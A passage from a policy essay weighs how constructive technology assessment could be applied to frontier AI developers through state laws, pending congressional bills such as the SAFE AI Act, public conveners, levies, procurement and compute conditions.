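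The Act already requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, and a company that plans a large training run usually knows this before the run starts. The notice would be very useful to a CTA organiser, because it contains the information that the standing panel lacked when it missed the decision about training data. However, it goes only to the Commission and not to any panel.

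Laws in California, New York and Illinois center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. New York's law covers only developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million, so the maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

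These laws also focus on catastrophic harm. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A federal draft from the summer of 2026 left out the words "single incident", as the Future of Privacy Forum points out in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so harm that accumulated over many small events might have counted. Even under the looser wording, an assistant that keeps reminding a girl of her eating disorder would not count as a catastrophe. Most of what users, teachers or patients would raise in a CTA workshop falls outside the frontier laws, as do the effects that OpenAI's clinicians worked on. Privacy, consumer protection or product liability laws may apply, but usually after somebody has been hurt.

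Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July 2026. An auditor can check whether a company has kept its promises, which outsiders cannot currently do. But the company writes those promises itself, and an audit is poorly suited to judging whether they are the right ones.

### Three proposals in Congress

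The FRONTIER Act, as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, would have required a public report on each new model's capabilities, intended uses and risks, which the developer could redact to protect trade secrets or security. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* from Trahan's office (2026), violations would cost up to $1 million a day, and a Commerce Department official would license independent organisations to verify what the largest developers did. The Commerce Secretary could in some cases suspend a model's development as well as its sale, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. The original bill would also have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. Trahan's later revision no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to it.

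Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model. Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that independent monitors inside AI companies were among the most promising suggestions, and that only legislation could impose them on every company. The licence would have some influence on design, because a company that expects a refusal has reason to change its plans early, just as drug companies design their trials around what regulators will ask for years later. But the bill leaves testing to independent verifiers, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, see it as formalising what the Trump administration already does.

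The SAFE AI Act is the only rule in the table that would let an outsider tell a developer what to do about a model that does not yet exist. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies could deploy them internally or sell them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could impose limits "on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

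The bill has two weaknesses from the point of view of CTA. First, apart from the emergency power to halt a model, most of it would take effect 18 months after passage. If models go on improving at the rate METR reported in November, the length of task they can complete would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. Second, the evaluators would look for danger on the public's behalf, but no member of the public would be present. They might see the design of a memory feature months before its launch and have no reason to comment on it.

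### What CTA could use from the law

None of these proposals would require a company to hear from the people its models affect. The statute CTA needs could be quite short, requiring the company to give notice while a choice is still open and to reply, but leaving the decision to the company.

The European threshold rule goes some way towards requiring notice. American administrative law offers a model for the duty to reply. Since 1946 federal agencies have had to publish most of their proposed rules and invite comments from anyone, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. A legislature could require the same of a company that wants to change its behaviour specification. Agencies often take a year or more to do this, and companies with lawyers send many of the most detailed comments, so a version for AI would need a shorter period, perhaps 30 days, and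 somebody to help patients and teachers take part. INRA's public answer to its panel showed that replies matter a good deal.

In the United States, such a law might not survive a constitutional challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, because the state was compelling them to speak on a controversial subject. Requiring companies to explain why a chatbot refuses political requests would raise the same objection, but requiring them to explain how long they store conversations seems much more likely to survive a challenge.

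Verification may offer an easier route. If Congress creates licensed verifiers, as two of the three proposals would, it could require them to consult people who deal with the harms in question before judging a model. A verifier studying hacking risks, for example, would have to talk to a hospital's computer staff as well as the developer's engineers. This would cost little and cause little delay, but the consultation would come late in a model's development and cover only the dangers the bills already name.

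### Who could convene the meetings

NOTA, now the Rathenau Institute, is the obvious precedent for a public convener. A parliamentary body can invite a company's critics without the company's approval, and the Rathenau Institute has run panels and debates for decades. But it serves Dutch legislators, and no leading AI developer depends on them. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, now writes technology assessments, though these are reports, like those of the Office of Technology Assessment before it. A European body could do more, because the Commission has legal powers over general-purpose models and parliamentary offices in many countries already work together in a network.

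Government AI institutes have access that parliamentary bodies lack. CAISI tests models and develops voluntary standards, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Its staff can handle secrets and talk to engineers, but they have little experience with patients or teachers, and the institute's priorities can change with the administration. If the SAFE AI Act passed, CAISI would also set limits on AI companies, and engineers would speak more cautiously at any meeting it organised.

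*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) also warns that compulsory testing binds companies only as far as CAISI has the staff to keep up with releases. It adds that with only about five frontier companies, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The small number would also help a public convener of CTA, because one team could know every company, as van Merkerk knew most of the Dutch lab-on-a-chip field.

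Universities ran the Dutch exercises, and their researchers are the most likely to publish an unwelcome finding. But they have no right to enter a private company, and no statute now under discussion would give them one. The companies have everything else a convener needs: the schedule, the engineers and the authority to change the product. Schot accepted that the go-between might be one of their own employees. This is probably the quickest arrangement for inexpensive choices, such as how an assistant words a reminder. If a choice might cost the company money, its own staff would struggle to raise the awkward question, let alone keep it on the agenda.

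The most workable arrangement is probably for a university team to run the meetings under a public mandate, while a government institute receives the notices of training runs and passes on what the team needs to know. Each company would have to name a manager who attends the meetings and can approve changes. The three organisations would have to cooperate, and a company could exploit disagreements between the other two, but no single organisation has all the independence, access and authority needed.

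### The 1% proposal and its possible replacements

The founders of CTA wanted technology subsidies to pay for assessment, and in 1987 NOTA recommended that every technology subsidy programme spend at least 1% of its funds on it. The requirement would have applied when a ministry awarded grants, which is when research teams most wanted to please it, and the ministry could have withheld money from teams without assessors. The assessment money would also have arrived before the engineers had settled much of the design. Every subsidised team would have paid the same share, so none could have complained that a rival had escaped the cost. NanoNed later showed that researchers could accept such an arrangement.

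A rule enforced by withdrawing grants would not affect a company that trains models with its investors' money. It would cover publicly funded projects, such as the Swiss national model, but almost none of the models that most people use.

A levy would come closest to restoring it. A developer that just meets New York's revenue threshold would pay $500,000 a year at a rate of 0.1%, and two such developers would cover a standing panel with a small staff. Similarly, American drug companies have paid fees since 1992 that fund much of the Food and Drug Administration's reviewing. Critics say these fees have made the agency too eager to please the companies. A levy for CTA would therefore need to go into a fund the companies do not control. It would pay for meetings but would not require anyone at the companies to listen.

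Public contracts have more force, because the buyer can refuse to buy. Governments already use them to influence how models behave. A 2025 executive order told US agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and a 2026 House bill devotes part of a title to procurement. Agencies could also use contracts to require developers to meet nurses before each major release.

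The government in office writes the clauses in its procurement contracts. Early in 2026 the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department was using its purchasing power to seek fewer limits on a model. Anthropic held out, although this harmed the company to some extent, and went to court. Supporters of constructive technology assessment who want to work through procurement would do better to ask for a procedure, such as meetings and written replies, than for particular behaviour, because a later government would have less to gain from reversing a procedure.

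Governments can also grant or withhold computing power. California's SB 53 provides for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and in February 2025 the European Commission announced a 20-billion-euro fund for very large AI computing centres. NOTA's rule would fit such schemes almost unchanged, and 1% of the European fund would be 200 million euros, far more than anybody has spent on CTA. However, public computing is mostly sought by start-ups and universities, while OpenAI and Google build or rent their own.

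AI companies need permission to build data centres, and local governments could attach conditions to it. But American courts expect the conditions on a building permit to relate to the building's effects. A county can ask a company to pay for the water its data centre uses, but it would have trouble justifying a condition about what a chatbot remembers. Conditions on chip sales would reach further, but they would require a government to know which chips are training which model.
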